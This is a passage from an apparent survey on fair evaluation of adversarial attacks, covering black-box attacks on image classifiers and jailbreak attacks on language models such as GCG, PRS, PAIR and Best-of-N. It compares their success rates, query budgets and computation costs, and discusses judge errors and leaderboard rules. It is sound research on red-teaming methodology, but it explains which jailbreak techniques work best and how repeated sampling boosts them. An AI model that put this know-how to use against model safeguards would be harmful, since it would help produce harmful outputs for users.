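M(x) is the list of true scores, M̃(x) is the altered list, and ξ limits how far the two may differ. When the quantity in angle brackets is negative, a small step that narrows the visible gap widens the real one. An attack that follows estimated gradients then moves in the wrong direction, and a random search such as the Square Attack keeps bad changes and rejects good ones.

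Javeri and colleagues say that their defence provably slows attacks that estimate gradients. Their theorem gives an upper bound on how far such an attack may be from finishing, and the defence raises that bound. The higher bound takes away a guarantee that the attack will succeed, but it doesn't prove that the attack will be slow. The better evidence comes from experiments with four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

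The defence also never changes the highest-scoring label, so an input fools the defended system exactly when it fools the original classifier. The two therefore have identical worst-case robust accuracy, and any benefit from the defence can appear only in results for attackers who use the scores. A decision-based attack, which uses only the label, would work equally well with or without the defence.

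## Differences between one black-box attack and another

The term "black-box" covers both attacks that use a model's scores and attacks that use only its labels, but Javeri and colleagues' defence hinders only those that use scores. The term also covers attackers who never query the target and attackers who query it 100,000 times, so a single black-box column in a results table can mix results from very different attackers.

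### Twenty-four kinds of black-box attacker

In their survey of 164 attacks, Suya and colleagues sorted the attackers by:

- whether they can query the target before submitting the final input
- what the target returns: only the label, the scores of the top few classes, or every score
- how far their own data overlap with the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely
- whether they have enough data to train a useful model

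An attacker either sends no queries or gets one of three kinds of answer, which makes four levels of access. Three degrees of overlap and two of quantity bring the total to 24 combinations. These four are put together from examples in the survey:

| Attacker | What the target returns | Attacker's own data | Attacks in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to fool a medical image classifier that only its owner can query | Nothing | Plenty, but of unrelated images | None |
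| Wants to get past a face-recognition check | Match or no match | A few photographs taken in the same conditions as the training images | Several |
| Uses a cloud vision service | Scores of the top few labels | None | One |
| Owns a device with the model sealed inside a secure enclave | Every score | None | Many |

Pretrained models complicate this scheme. An attacker who downloads a classifier trained on data similar to the target's training data benefits from data they never had. Suya and colleagues count this attacker as having no data, but classify the attack by how well the downloaded model's training data match the target's.

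Twelve of the 24 combinations contain no attacks. No attack in the survey assumes a large amount of poorly matched data, although anyone can collect such data from the internet. Only one was designed for an interface that returns the top few scores, as many commercial services do. It comes from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which had already divided black-box attacks into separate threat models for limited queries, partial scores and labels only.

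### An attack that did worse with more information

The nesting argument also applies to black-box attackers, since an attacker who sees the top score can ignore it and run a label-only attack. But Suya and colleagues found that attacks designed to use the top score usually did worse than a label-only attack.

Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which must make the model output one particular wrong class. The interface returned only the top class and its score, and the attacker had up to 100,000 queries. The target class is usually not the top class, so the attacker can't tell whether its score is rising. They therefore adapted the Square Attack to start from an image of the target class and move towards the original while keeping that class on top. As the number of queries grew, the adapted attack clearly beat the 2018 attack, and its success rate passed 30%. But SignFlip, which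 uses only the label, did better over most of the query range.

A table that listed only attacks designed for top scores would have made the model look more robust than it was. Extra information can help an attack a great deal if the attack uses it well. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks given every score succeeded almost every time.

### A claim that depended on substitute models

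The paper that introduced ODS-RGF reported that it beat the Square Attack. ODS-RGF uses gradients from substitute models to choose its queries, while the Square Attack does not use substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four substitutes in the simplest way they could, by running a transfer attack first and then using the Square Attack only on the images where the transfer had failed.

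| Attack | Uses the substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as the plain Square Attack but more than ten times as many as the hybrid. All three attacks use the model's scores, so even a table with a separate column for score-based attacks would have put them in the same column.

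The number of queries can fall further with more substitutes. BASES, the attack from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), uses 20 substitute models and needs about three queries on average for a successful targeted attack, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods. Readers can't interpret a query count without knowing which models the attacker already had.

### Equal steps or equal time

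The main resource a transfer attack uses is computation on the attacker's own machine. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks after 100 steps, and again after 30 minutes on each batch of five images.

SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM when both attacks ran for the same number of steps, but the order reversed when they ran for the same time, because each MIDI-FGSM step takes about half as long. MIDI-FGSM's success rate also rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it had enough steps, so stopping at the usual number of steps had badly understated its success rate.

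Running time depends on the hardware and the code, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't determine when a transfer attack should stop. The adversarial examples fooled the substitutes almost immediately, while success against the target kept rising. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the attack was still making progress on the substitutes. A researcher who reports the best step after seeing the target's outputs gives the attacker feedback that would require queries.

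The ranking of query attacks can also depend on whether queries or running time are measured. BayesOpt, a label-only attack that does a lot of computation to choose each query, beat the simpler RayS attack when both had few queries. When Suya and colleagues compared them by local running time instead, RayS had a much higher success rate. An attacker who fears that many queries would be detected might therefore choose BayesOpt, while one with a slow computer would choose RayS.

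Some papers now report these costs. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) lists time and memory beside success rates. In one test, its selective attack and a standard attack on four substitutes both averaged 45.2% success, but the selective attack took 4.6 minutes instead of 5.4 and used 13.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 18.4. (Computation as a common measure for attacks on language models comes up in the next section.)

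### Attacks on cloud services

Researchers usually test black-box attacks on a model running on their own machines. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a workshop paper, argue that this exaggerates the danger to cloud services. The longer version of their study, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), identifies several mistakes:

- Many researchers change the raw pixel values directly. Cloud services receive encoded files, often JPEGs, and the compression can remove part of the change.
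- Some attack the image after it has been resized for the model. This assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size, and it leaves fewer pixels to search.
- The Bandits attack sends pixel values below 0 or above 255 while it estimates gradients. Cloud services don't accept such images.
- Query counts ignore delay. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds for one. At that rate, 1,000 queries sent one after another take between 8 and 33 minutes.

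Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with up to 1,000 queries each, both on local models and through a cloud service. The Square Attack and Bandits succeeded less often through the cloud service. A simpler attack, SimBA, succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting.

However, Wu and colleagues ran the success-rate tests on a cloud service they had built themselves, using three older public classifiers. On the commercial services Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, they measured response times. Those measurements also weaken the point about delay, at least for Google. One request to Google took 447 milliseconds, but 20 sent together took 1,125 milliseconds in total, or about 56 each. Sending requests together helped much less on Imagga.

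An attacker who works out how a service prepares its images can also fool it with much smaller changes. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested a decision-based attack that had to change images by an average Euclidean distance of 3.6 to fool a classifier without preprocessing. When the system first shrank large images with bilinear resizing, a common method, the same attack needed a distance of 25.5, while a version that accounted for the resizing needed 6.0. Identifying which of the usual resizing methods a system used took about 49 queries on average.

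Wu and colleagues' results are good evidence that published attacks lose strength when researchers run them unchanged on a complete system, but much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the attacker can adapt.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured how often transfer attacks built from 200 images in ten classes succeeded against commercial services. These services return several labels from their own long lists, so the researchers first had to decide what counted as success. For one photograph of a baseball, Amazon's AWS gave "Sports" 91.7%, "Sphere" 86.7% and "Baseball" 78.9%. They matched the labels to the ten classes by hand and ignored those with low scores. They set the cut-off at 50% for Google and AWS but 10% for Baidu and Alibaba's Aliyun, which tend to give lower scores.

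The table gives average results over many combinations of substitute and attack method.

| Service | Correct class missing from the answer | Wrong class predicted by the substitute present |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun looks the most robust if success means removing the correct class, but almost the least robust if it means adding a particular wrong one. An attack can fail by the first definition and succeed by the second on the same image, because a service may return the right label and the wrong one together. Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the services on these results, which depend on their choice of classes and on how they matched the labels. The services will also have changed since 2022. But anyone who tests a system with its own set of labels still has to decide how to define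 success.

### How BlackboxBench divides the attacks

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, but ranked decision-based, score-based and transfer attacks separately. They reported the success rate with the mean and median number of queries for query attacks, and the success rate averaged over many targets for transfer attacks. They also tested the two types on different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) describes a benchmark with more than 30 transfer attacks and no query attacks.

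Separating query attacks from transfer attacks makes sense when comparing methods, because a transfer attack that never contacts the target has no query count to compare. But this division still groups attackers with different resources. The best score-based attack in BlackboxBench, MCG, and the best decision-based attack, CISA, both use substitute models. Zheng and colleagues put MCG in a "combination" category, so readers can distinguish it from the Square Attack, the best random-search method. They put CISA among the methods that estimate gradients, most of which don't use substitutes, so some of CISA's lead may come from the extra models. Suya and colleagues' hybrid shows how much an older attack can improve when it also uses substitute models.

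### Choosing which assumptions to state

Even when a researcher reports white-box and black-box results separately, the black-box results can describe several different attackers. People who favour combining the two categories could cite this as support, since access to the weights is only one of several things that can greatly change a result. But it is an equally strong objection to a combined figure reported without specifying the attacker.

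Splitting the results by every assumption doesn't work either. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, distinguishes black-box attacks that tamper with training data by whether the attacker sees scores or labels, has the real training data or a substitute, and gets feedback during training or after deployment. This detail helps when assessing the risks to one system, but in a results table it would leave few attacks in each category. Dividing Suya and colleagues' 24 combinations by two goals and two kinds of perturbation budget would produce 96 combinations, with fewer than two of the 164 attacks in each on average. Many of those attacks would also have been tested on different models.

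A researcher can avoid both problems by defining a single attacker for the black-box column. If that attacker sees all the scores and can download public models, hybrid attacks belong in the column alongside score-based, label-only and transfer attacks. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) uses a more limited attacker, who has training data and builds a substitute model but never queries the target. It tests language models and conventional classifiers on the same adversarial examples, so differences in attack success between them can't come from differences in access.

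The most important details to report are the query budget and what the interface returns, because they can make the difference between a 20% success rate and one near 100%. Reports should also name any substitute models, since using four of them cut the Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117. The caption should state what counted as success and whether the attack went through the complete system, including any resizing or compression. The amount of data the attacker has also matters, but Suya and colleagues found too few tests of its effect to show how much.

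Reports should also make clear whether the target's weights are public. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, lists the substitute models used in each of seven attacks. It also notes that its "access" column describes how the researchers accessed each model, not whether anyone can download it.

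## Giving attacks on language models equal budgets

Gradient attacks on language models usually differ from prompt-only attacks in more than their access to the model. Researchers may let one run longer, make more attempts or use more unusual text. One proposal is to make these other conditions equal and then compare all the attacks in one table. Several groups have tried this with jailbreaks since 2024, and their results show which differences this approach can remove.

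### A limit on unusual text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran five attacks under a single threat model. The attacker sends one prompt and reads one reply, and can't change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or write the start of the reply. They used the same 300 harmful requests, safety instructions and judge for all five attacks. The targets were ten small open models from 2023 and 2024.

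Three of the attacks matter most here. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. PRS, the random-search attack that JailbreakBench lists under "Logprob access", replaces tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary language, using the target's replies as feedback.

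GCG and PRS tend to produce gibberish, which an operator could filter out. Boreiko and colleagues therefore limited how unusual the text may be, much as a perturbation budget limits changes to an image. They counted short token sequences in a collection of about a trillion tokens and used the counts to estimate how likely each token is, given the tokens S just before it:

$$P(w_n\mid S)=\frac{C(S,w_n)}{C(S)},\qquad \mathrm{PPL}_N(S_W)=\left(\prod_{n=N}^{W}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid S)}\right)^{\frac{1}{W-N+1}}$$

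C is the number of times a sequence occurs, with one added so that unseen sequences don't get a probability of zero. N is the length of the sequences counted, and W is the length of the stretch of text scored. The second formula gives the perplexity, which is higher for more unusual text. With N = 2 and W = 8, it is the geometric mean of 1/P over the seven neighbouring pairs in eight tokens. A prompt is allowed if every stretch of eight tokens scores below 38,276. In natural text, 99.9% of such stretches score below this threshold.

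A text can pass the perplexity limit with an occasional very unlikely pair, but not with several. If six of the seven pairs each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the text passes. With two one-in-a-billion pairs, the perplexity is about 52,000 and the text fails.

Without any changes to the attacks, the limit reduced PRS to 0% success on every model and GCG to at most 3%. Comparing the attacks at that point would have been unfair, because nobody had designed GCG or PRS to meet the limit. Boreiko and colleagues re-tuned all five attacks to discard text that broke it, tried several versions of each and kept the best. These are the average success rates over the ten models:

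| Attack | How it finds a prompt | Original attack, no limit | Re-tuned, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Gradients | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Varies ready-made prompts | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Builds on the target's likely next tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |

GCG needs the most access to the model but does far worse than PRS. This doesn't show that gradients are of little use, because PRS places the request inside a human-written template, while GCG only adds a string to the end. The judge also checked PRS at up to ten points in its search, whereas GCG normally produces a single response when it finishes. A better test of gradients would give both methods the same template and the same number of checks.

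The limit on unusual text is also less neutral than a limit on pixel changes. It rejected 0.3% of the original English requests but 68.7% of their Finnish translations, because the text collection is mostly English. An attack in Finnish would therefore look weaker for reasons unrelated to the target model.

### Counting computation

Boreiko and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. A model with d parameters needs about 2dk operations to process k tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters that reads and writes 300 tokens in total uses about 4.2 trillion. Working backwards through the model to get gradients takes about twice that many operations in addition. The total also includes the operations of any other models the attack uses.

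Each attack kept its own stopping rule, so the averages in the table do not compare success rates at equal computation. PAIR ran 20 conversations of three rounds each, GCG ran for up to 500 steps, and PRS ran for up to 100,000. The paper also plots success against computation, and PRS does best there too.

FLOPs don't include earlier human work. As Boreiko and colleagues point out, a list of ready-made jailbreaks would add nothing to the count, and both PRS and AutoDAN start from ready-made text. They argue that such text has limited value because developers will probably patch new models against it. That is reasonable for future models, but the ten models in the experiment were already fixed, so PRS benefited from its template while the work of writing it went uncounted.

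Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, made computation the main measure. They recorded how many trillions of operations (TFLOPs) an attack used on average before it had succeeded on half of the requests. Against Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, they compared GCG and PAIR with an attack that picks at random from eight written templates:

| Attack | Success within ten steps | TFLOPs to reach 50% success |
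|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
| Templates | 94% | 22.8 |

PAIR is slightly ahead of the templates after ten steps, but the templates reach 50% with about 40% less computation. GCG uses by far the most computation, since each of its steps tests 128 candidate prompts.

GCG needed about 10 times as much computation as PAIR, and 18 times as much as the templates, to reach the same 50%. But ten steps is a very short run for GCG, and Boreiko and colleagues allowed it up to 500. The comparison is good evidence that GCG is a poor choice for an attacker with little computing power, but only weak evidence about an attacker with a lot.

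Run length may also help explain a disagreement between studies. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of attack by how much computation the attacker uses and finds that prompt-based methods are more efficient than optimization. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG beat PAIR by 24% to 13%, but they gave GCG a long run and stopped PAIR after three rounds. Their targets also had strict safety instructions.

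Researchers also disagree about whether a model is safer when attacks on it need more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that increasing the computation needed could protect a model, as could making attacks fail more often. Boreiko and colleagues are wary of this and say such increases can give a false sense of robustness. When they replaced their limit with one based on the target model's own perplexity, PRS's median computation rose by a factor of about 4.5, but it still succeeded on 62% of requests.

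The budget needed to find an attack is a more useful measure of safety when every request needs its own search, because the attacker has to repeat the work each time. If one prompt works for many requests, somebody can find it once and publish it, so requiring a large budget to find it protects very little.

### Calls, detection and money

An attacker outside the company that runs a model may worry less about computation than about getting caught. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each attack the same number of calls to the target model, counting each response as one call. The paper notes that repeated harmful requests can hit rate limits, trigger abuse detection or get an account suspended. Outsiders can also count calls exactly, but can only estimate the FLOPs a closed model uses.

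The budget changed which attack did better. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues compared TAP, in which a second model develops and prunes a tree of prompts, with Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of the request. TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. A table with only one of these budgets would give a ranking that holds for some attackers but not others.

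Counting only calls to the target model leaves out other work an attack requires. In another test, which allowed up to 20 target calls per request, TAP made about 50 calls on average to its own attacking model, while Best-of-N made none. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their count excludes the number of tokens, the price of access and the time people spend writing templates.

These costs are difficult to combine into a single dollar figure. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that FLOPs convert into dollars by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract. An attack may use both a rented closed model and the attacker's own machine, each with a different factor, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can have very different bills. The price of a suspended account is even harder to include.

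Even the best way to run a single attack depends on the unit of the budget. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies attackers who can either write a new variation of a prompt or draw another response to an existing one. If both count equally against the budget, the attacker should use all of it on new variations. If the budget is in FLOPs, drawing several responses per variation can be better, because the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

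### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when it makes sense to compare two success rates. The quantity they want to estimate is the probability that a jailbreak achieves a harmful goal under stated conditions, including the attacker's access and resources.

They say a comparison is sound if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two quantities being estimated are worth comparing. A medical trial would lack it if doctors compared three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, even if they recorded the deaths accurately. Measurement validity means that each reported rate is a good estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure.

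Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed generation exploitation. This attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG.

The two attacks did not get the same number of tries. For each request, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model chose the most promising. GCG ran for 500 steps but got only one response at the end. If s(R) is 1 when response R is a success and 0 otherwise, the two estimands are roughly

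$$\alpha_{392}=\mathbb{P}\left[\max_{1\le j\le 392}s(R_j)=1\right],\qquad \alpha_{1}=\mathbb{P}\left[s(R)=1\right]$$

Suppose each response to some request has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 392 tries is then 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Even with a 0.1% chance per response, it would be about 32%. The reported gap could therefore come largely from the number of tries.

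This doesn't show that GCG was the better attack. To find out, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces during its 500 steps.

They also tested whether the settings themselves made Llama 2 less safe. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% across most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings made the model's word choices more random.

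Suppose that under one setting, a model always answers the same 20 out of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80. Under another setting, it has a 20% chance of answering each request on each try. Both settings have a single-response success rate of 20%. With 49 tries per request, the success rate stays at 20% under the first setting but rises to almost 100% under the second.

### Repeated sampling as a baseline

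If extra tries help this much, a new jailbreak should at least beat an attacker who just sends the original request many times. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods and drew 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, using highly random sampling. At least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier evaluation had a success rate of 88% with about 50 tries, though under a different judge.

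The 83% probably overstates how easily repetition gets a model to do something harmful, because some of the requests were mild. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the company policy for only one of ten requests in the political activities category. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. These mild requests could also inflate the jailbreak's 88%, so the small gap between the two figures is still a reason to be cautious about crediting the jailbreak with most of its success.

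In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from optimization on a different set of requests. With 50 responses per request, repetition alone succeeded on 46% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, while a version of GCG with an objective designed for repeated sampling succeeded on 84%. Even with 1,000 responses per request, repetition alone reached 65%.

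That comparison equalizes responses but not computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes as much computation as about 92 responses, so the 250 steps behind the 84% take as much as roughly 23,000 responses. Their results don't show how well repetition alone would do with that many tries. GCG is clearly the better attack when responses are limited, but this is less certain when computation is limited.

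In its usual form, GCG uses its computation inefficiently, because it samples only one response, which takes less than 0.01% of the total. Beyer and colleagues raised attack success by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation by moving some of it from optimization to repeated sampling. A fair comparison should therefore give every attack the same total computation and also let each one divide it well.

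The number of tries can also change which *model* looks safer. With one response per request, 250 steps of standard GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, the attack succeeded on 87% against Gemma and 79% against Llama.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that adversarial text in a prompt can make attack success grow exponentially with the number of responses, instead of at a slow polynomial rate. A comparison at one number of responses may therefore be a poor guide to the result at another, so it is safer to report a curve of success over several budgets than a single figure.

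### Errors by the judge

Equal budgets don't help if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Let α be the true success rate for a single response, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

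Their two equally safe systems, with measured rates of 60% and 46%, fit this formula if the judge recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second. The judge's overall accuracy is the same on both systems, so checking accuracy alone would miss the problem.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Boreiko and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 2,000 responses. The last column below shows the average rate each judge would produce, according to the formula, if the true rate were 50%.

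| Judge | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 42% | 3% | 30.5% |
| Llama2-13B, HarmBench | 18% | 4% | 43% |
| Llama3-70B, the team's own instructions | 6% | 10% | 52% |

Using the same judge for every attack removes the differences in this table, but the judge may still make more errors on some attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that gibberish strings may cause rambling answers that a judge mistakes for successes, which would favour GCG and PRS over attacks written in ordinary language.

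The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave rates of 64% and 36%.

Repeated tries make false alarms more serious. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 4% of its responses. If these errors were independent, the judge would flag at least one of 50 responses for 87% of requests. In practice the figure would probably be lower, since a model's refusals tend to resemble each other and a judge that gets one right will usually get the next right too. But a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one response can make a best-of-50 result unreliable, so researchers should have people check the responses that the judge counts as successes.

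### The difference that equal budgets can't remove

Better experiments could fix most of these problems. The comparison with generation exploitation could have given GCG 392 tries, and the comparison with PRS could have given it the same template. Researchers can measure a judge's errors separately for each attack and target, and correct for them. None of this requires separate tables for white-box and black-box attacks. In the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31, the attack that needed gradients had the lower score, so its extra access can't explain the gap.

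Equal budgets don't equalize access, because an attacker without the weights can't compute gradients at any budget. Boreiko and colleagues allowed white-box access for all five attacks, although they note that only GCG requires it. Their table is therefore a reasonable comparison of the attacks available to someone who has the weights, but it is less useful to a company whose service returns only text.

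Attacks that don't use gradients may still need more than the model's text replies. PRS and BEAST both use the target's token probabilities, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* classes AutoDAN as white-box. Only PAIR works from the replies alone, so its 13% is the only figure in the table that such a company can apply directly to outsiders. Outsiders could do better with PRS if prompts built on an open model transferred to the company's model, but that would need to be measured separately.

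No single budget suits both white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker has the weights and can query a private copy without risking suspension, so a limit on calls matters little to them, while computation may matter a great deal. For a black-box attacker, the limit on calls can matter much more than computation.

White-box and black-box attacks can also lead to different conclusions about which model is safer, even with equal computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The table gives the TFLOPs each attack needed to reach 50% success.

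| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Not reached in ten steps | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |

After the safety training, PAIR and the templates needed a larger budget to succeed, but GCG became much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training used harmful prompts in natural language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. The result comes from one pair of small models and short runs of GCG. If it holds more widely, a company that keeps its weights secret would have reason to prefer the safety-trained version, while a company that publishes them would have to worry about GCG, the gradient attack. Averaging the results of the three attacks would hide this difference.

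## Which attacks one leaderboard should admit

A company can choose attacks that suit its own model, but the organisers of a public leaderboard need one set of rules for models they haven't seen yet. These rules vary widely between leaderboards. Some organisers run a fixed suite of white-box and black-box attacks and exclude defences that would defeat it. Others accept every attack and label it with the access it used. Still others accept only attacks that a person could type into a chat window.

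### Turning away some defences

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack, the suite of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, on the classifiers submitted to RobustBench. The perturbation budget is fixed. For the leaderboards that limit the change to each pixel, it is 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. A classifier must also meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
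- It makes no random choices when it runs.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop each time it classifies an image.

The merged figure depends on these conditions because most of AutoAttack's attacks need useful gradients. If a defence rounds its inputs, the figure depends almost entirely on the Square Attack. Random choices in a defence weaken the Square Attack too, and make the meaning of robust accuracy less clear. An optimisation loop makes gradients very slow or difficult to compute. In each case, AutoAttack could give a weak defence a high score, as it did with Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensemble, and so rank it above better ones.

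The three conditions don't exclude every defence that misleads AutoAttack. The dummy-class defence, for example, appears to meet all of them. RobustBench therefore has two further safeguards. First, AutoAttack prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. In 2021 this applied to one entry, Xiao and colleagues' model, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran the Square Attack 30 times instead of once. Second, the leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any outside evaluation. For the leading entries in 2021, this differed from the AutoAttack figure by less than 0.1 points.

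Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard. They preferred a reliable evaluation to one open to every defence, and they plan to relax the conditions if someone finds a dependable standard test for the excluded defences. They also knew of no competitive defence based only on zero gradients, so the first condition probably excludes little of value. The ban on randomness excludes more. For example, RobustBench would reject PubDef with added noise, which held up well against the Square Attack at small query budgets. An operator who worries only about outsiders can't use the leaderboard to find such defences. The merged figure doesn't help either, because RobustBench runs the Square Attack only on images that the other attacks failed to break.

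Two other leaderboards did not use a mixed suite. One used only RayS, an attack that relies on the model's output labels, and Croce and colleagues found that the leaderboard's robustness figures tended to be too high, even compared with those in the original papers. The other, RobustML, relied on outside researchers to submit attacks designed for each defence, which they seldom did, whereas a fixed suite gives every entry at least one serious test.

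RobustBench grew out of an older AutoAttack leaderboard, and according to its website, only RobustBench is still maintained. The top CIFAR-10 entry had a best known accuracy of 66.56% in 2021. The leading figure was 71.07% in about 2024, according to the top rows reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website.

### Accepting every attack

In 2024, Chao and colleagues opened JailbreakBench to white-box, black-box, transfer and adaptive attacks on language models, all scored with the same metrics. They thought the field was too young to restrict submissions to particular threat models, and they expected to revise the benchmark as the rules became more settled. However, attackers may not change the system prompt or write the start of the model's reply.

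Researchers who submit an attack must label it black-box, white-box or transfer. The public table also uses a fourth label, "Logprob access". A bigger problem is that one row can contain two kinds of attack. These are success rates from the 2024 paper:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Random search with a template | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

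GCG used the target's own gradients on Vicuna and Llama-2, but for the two closed GPT models, Chao and colleagues reused the suffixes it had found on Vicuna. Llama-2's 3% therefore comes from a search aimed at Llama-2 itself, while GPT-4's 4% comes only from prompts made for another model. The bottom row shows that neither figure indicated much robustness. A leaderboard that admitted only gradient attacks and their transfers would not have shown this.

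*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models. It distinguishes attackers who have no access to the target, those who can query it and those who have its parameters, but puts all the attacks on text models in one table. A dash marks each attack that couldn't be run on a closed model. The bottom row averages each attack's results over only the models it was run on, so the averages cover different sets of models. The last column below recalculates these averages for the 19 open models on which GCG ran.

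| Attack | Models in the printed average | Printed average | Average on the same 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19 | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| AutoDAN | 21 | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| TAP, transferred | 29 | 48.3% | 53.6% |
| TAP, run on the target | 29 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| GCG, transferred | 29 | 38.8% | 45.5% |

In the printed averages, GCG leads the transferred version of TAP by six points. When both are averaged over the same 19 models, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points and transferred TAP moves from third place to second. Transferred TAP's printed average includes closed models, among them three versions of Claude, on which it succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. GCG's average excludes these models because GCG never ran on them. (Even the recalculated figure for transferred GCG is not purely a transfer result, since the method built its prompts on four of the 19 models.) Mazeika and colleagues largely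 avoided the mismatch between model sets in their main chart, which ranks attacks on open models only.

Testers could not switch off the filters in the Claude and Gemini interfaces, so those results describe each model together with its filters. The open models had no filters. Mazeika and colleagues otherwise left filters out of the comparison because each one needs its own adaptive attack, while a fixed set of attacks can give a fair idea of how well a model's training protects it. Croce and colleagues had made much the same argument for restricting the defences on RobustBench.

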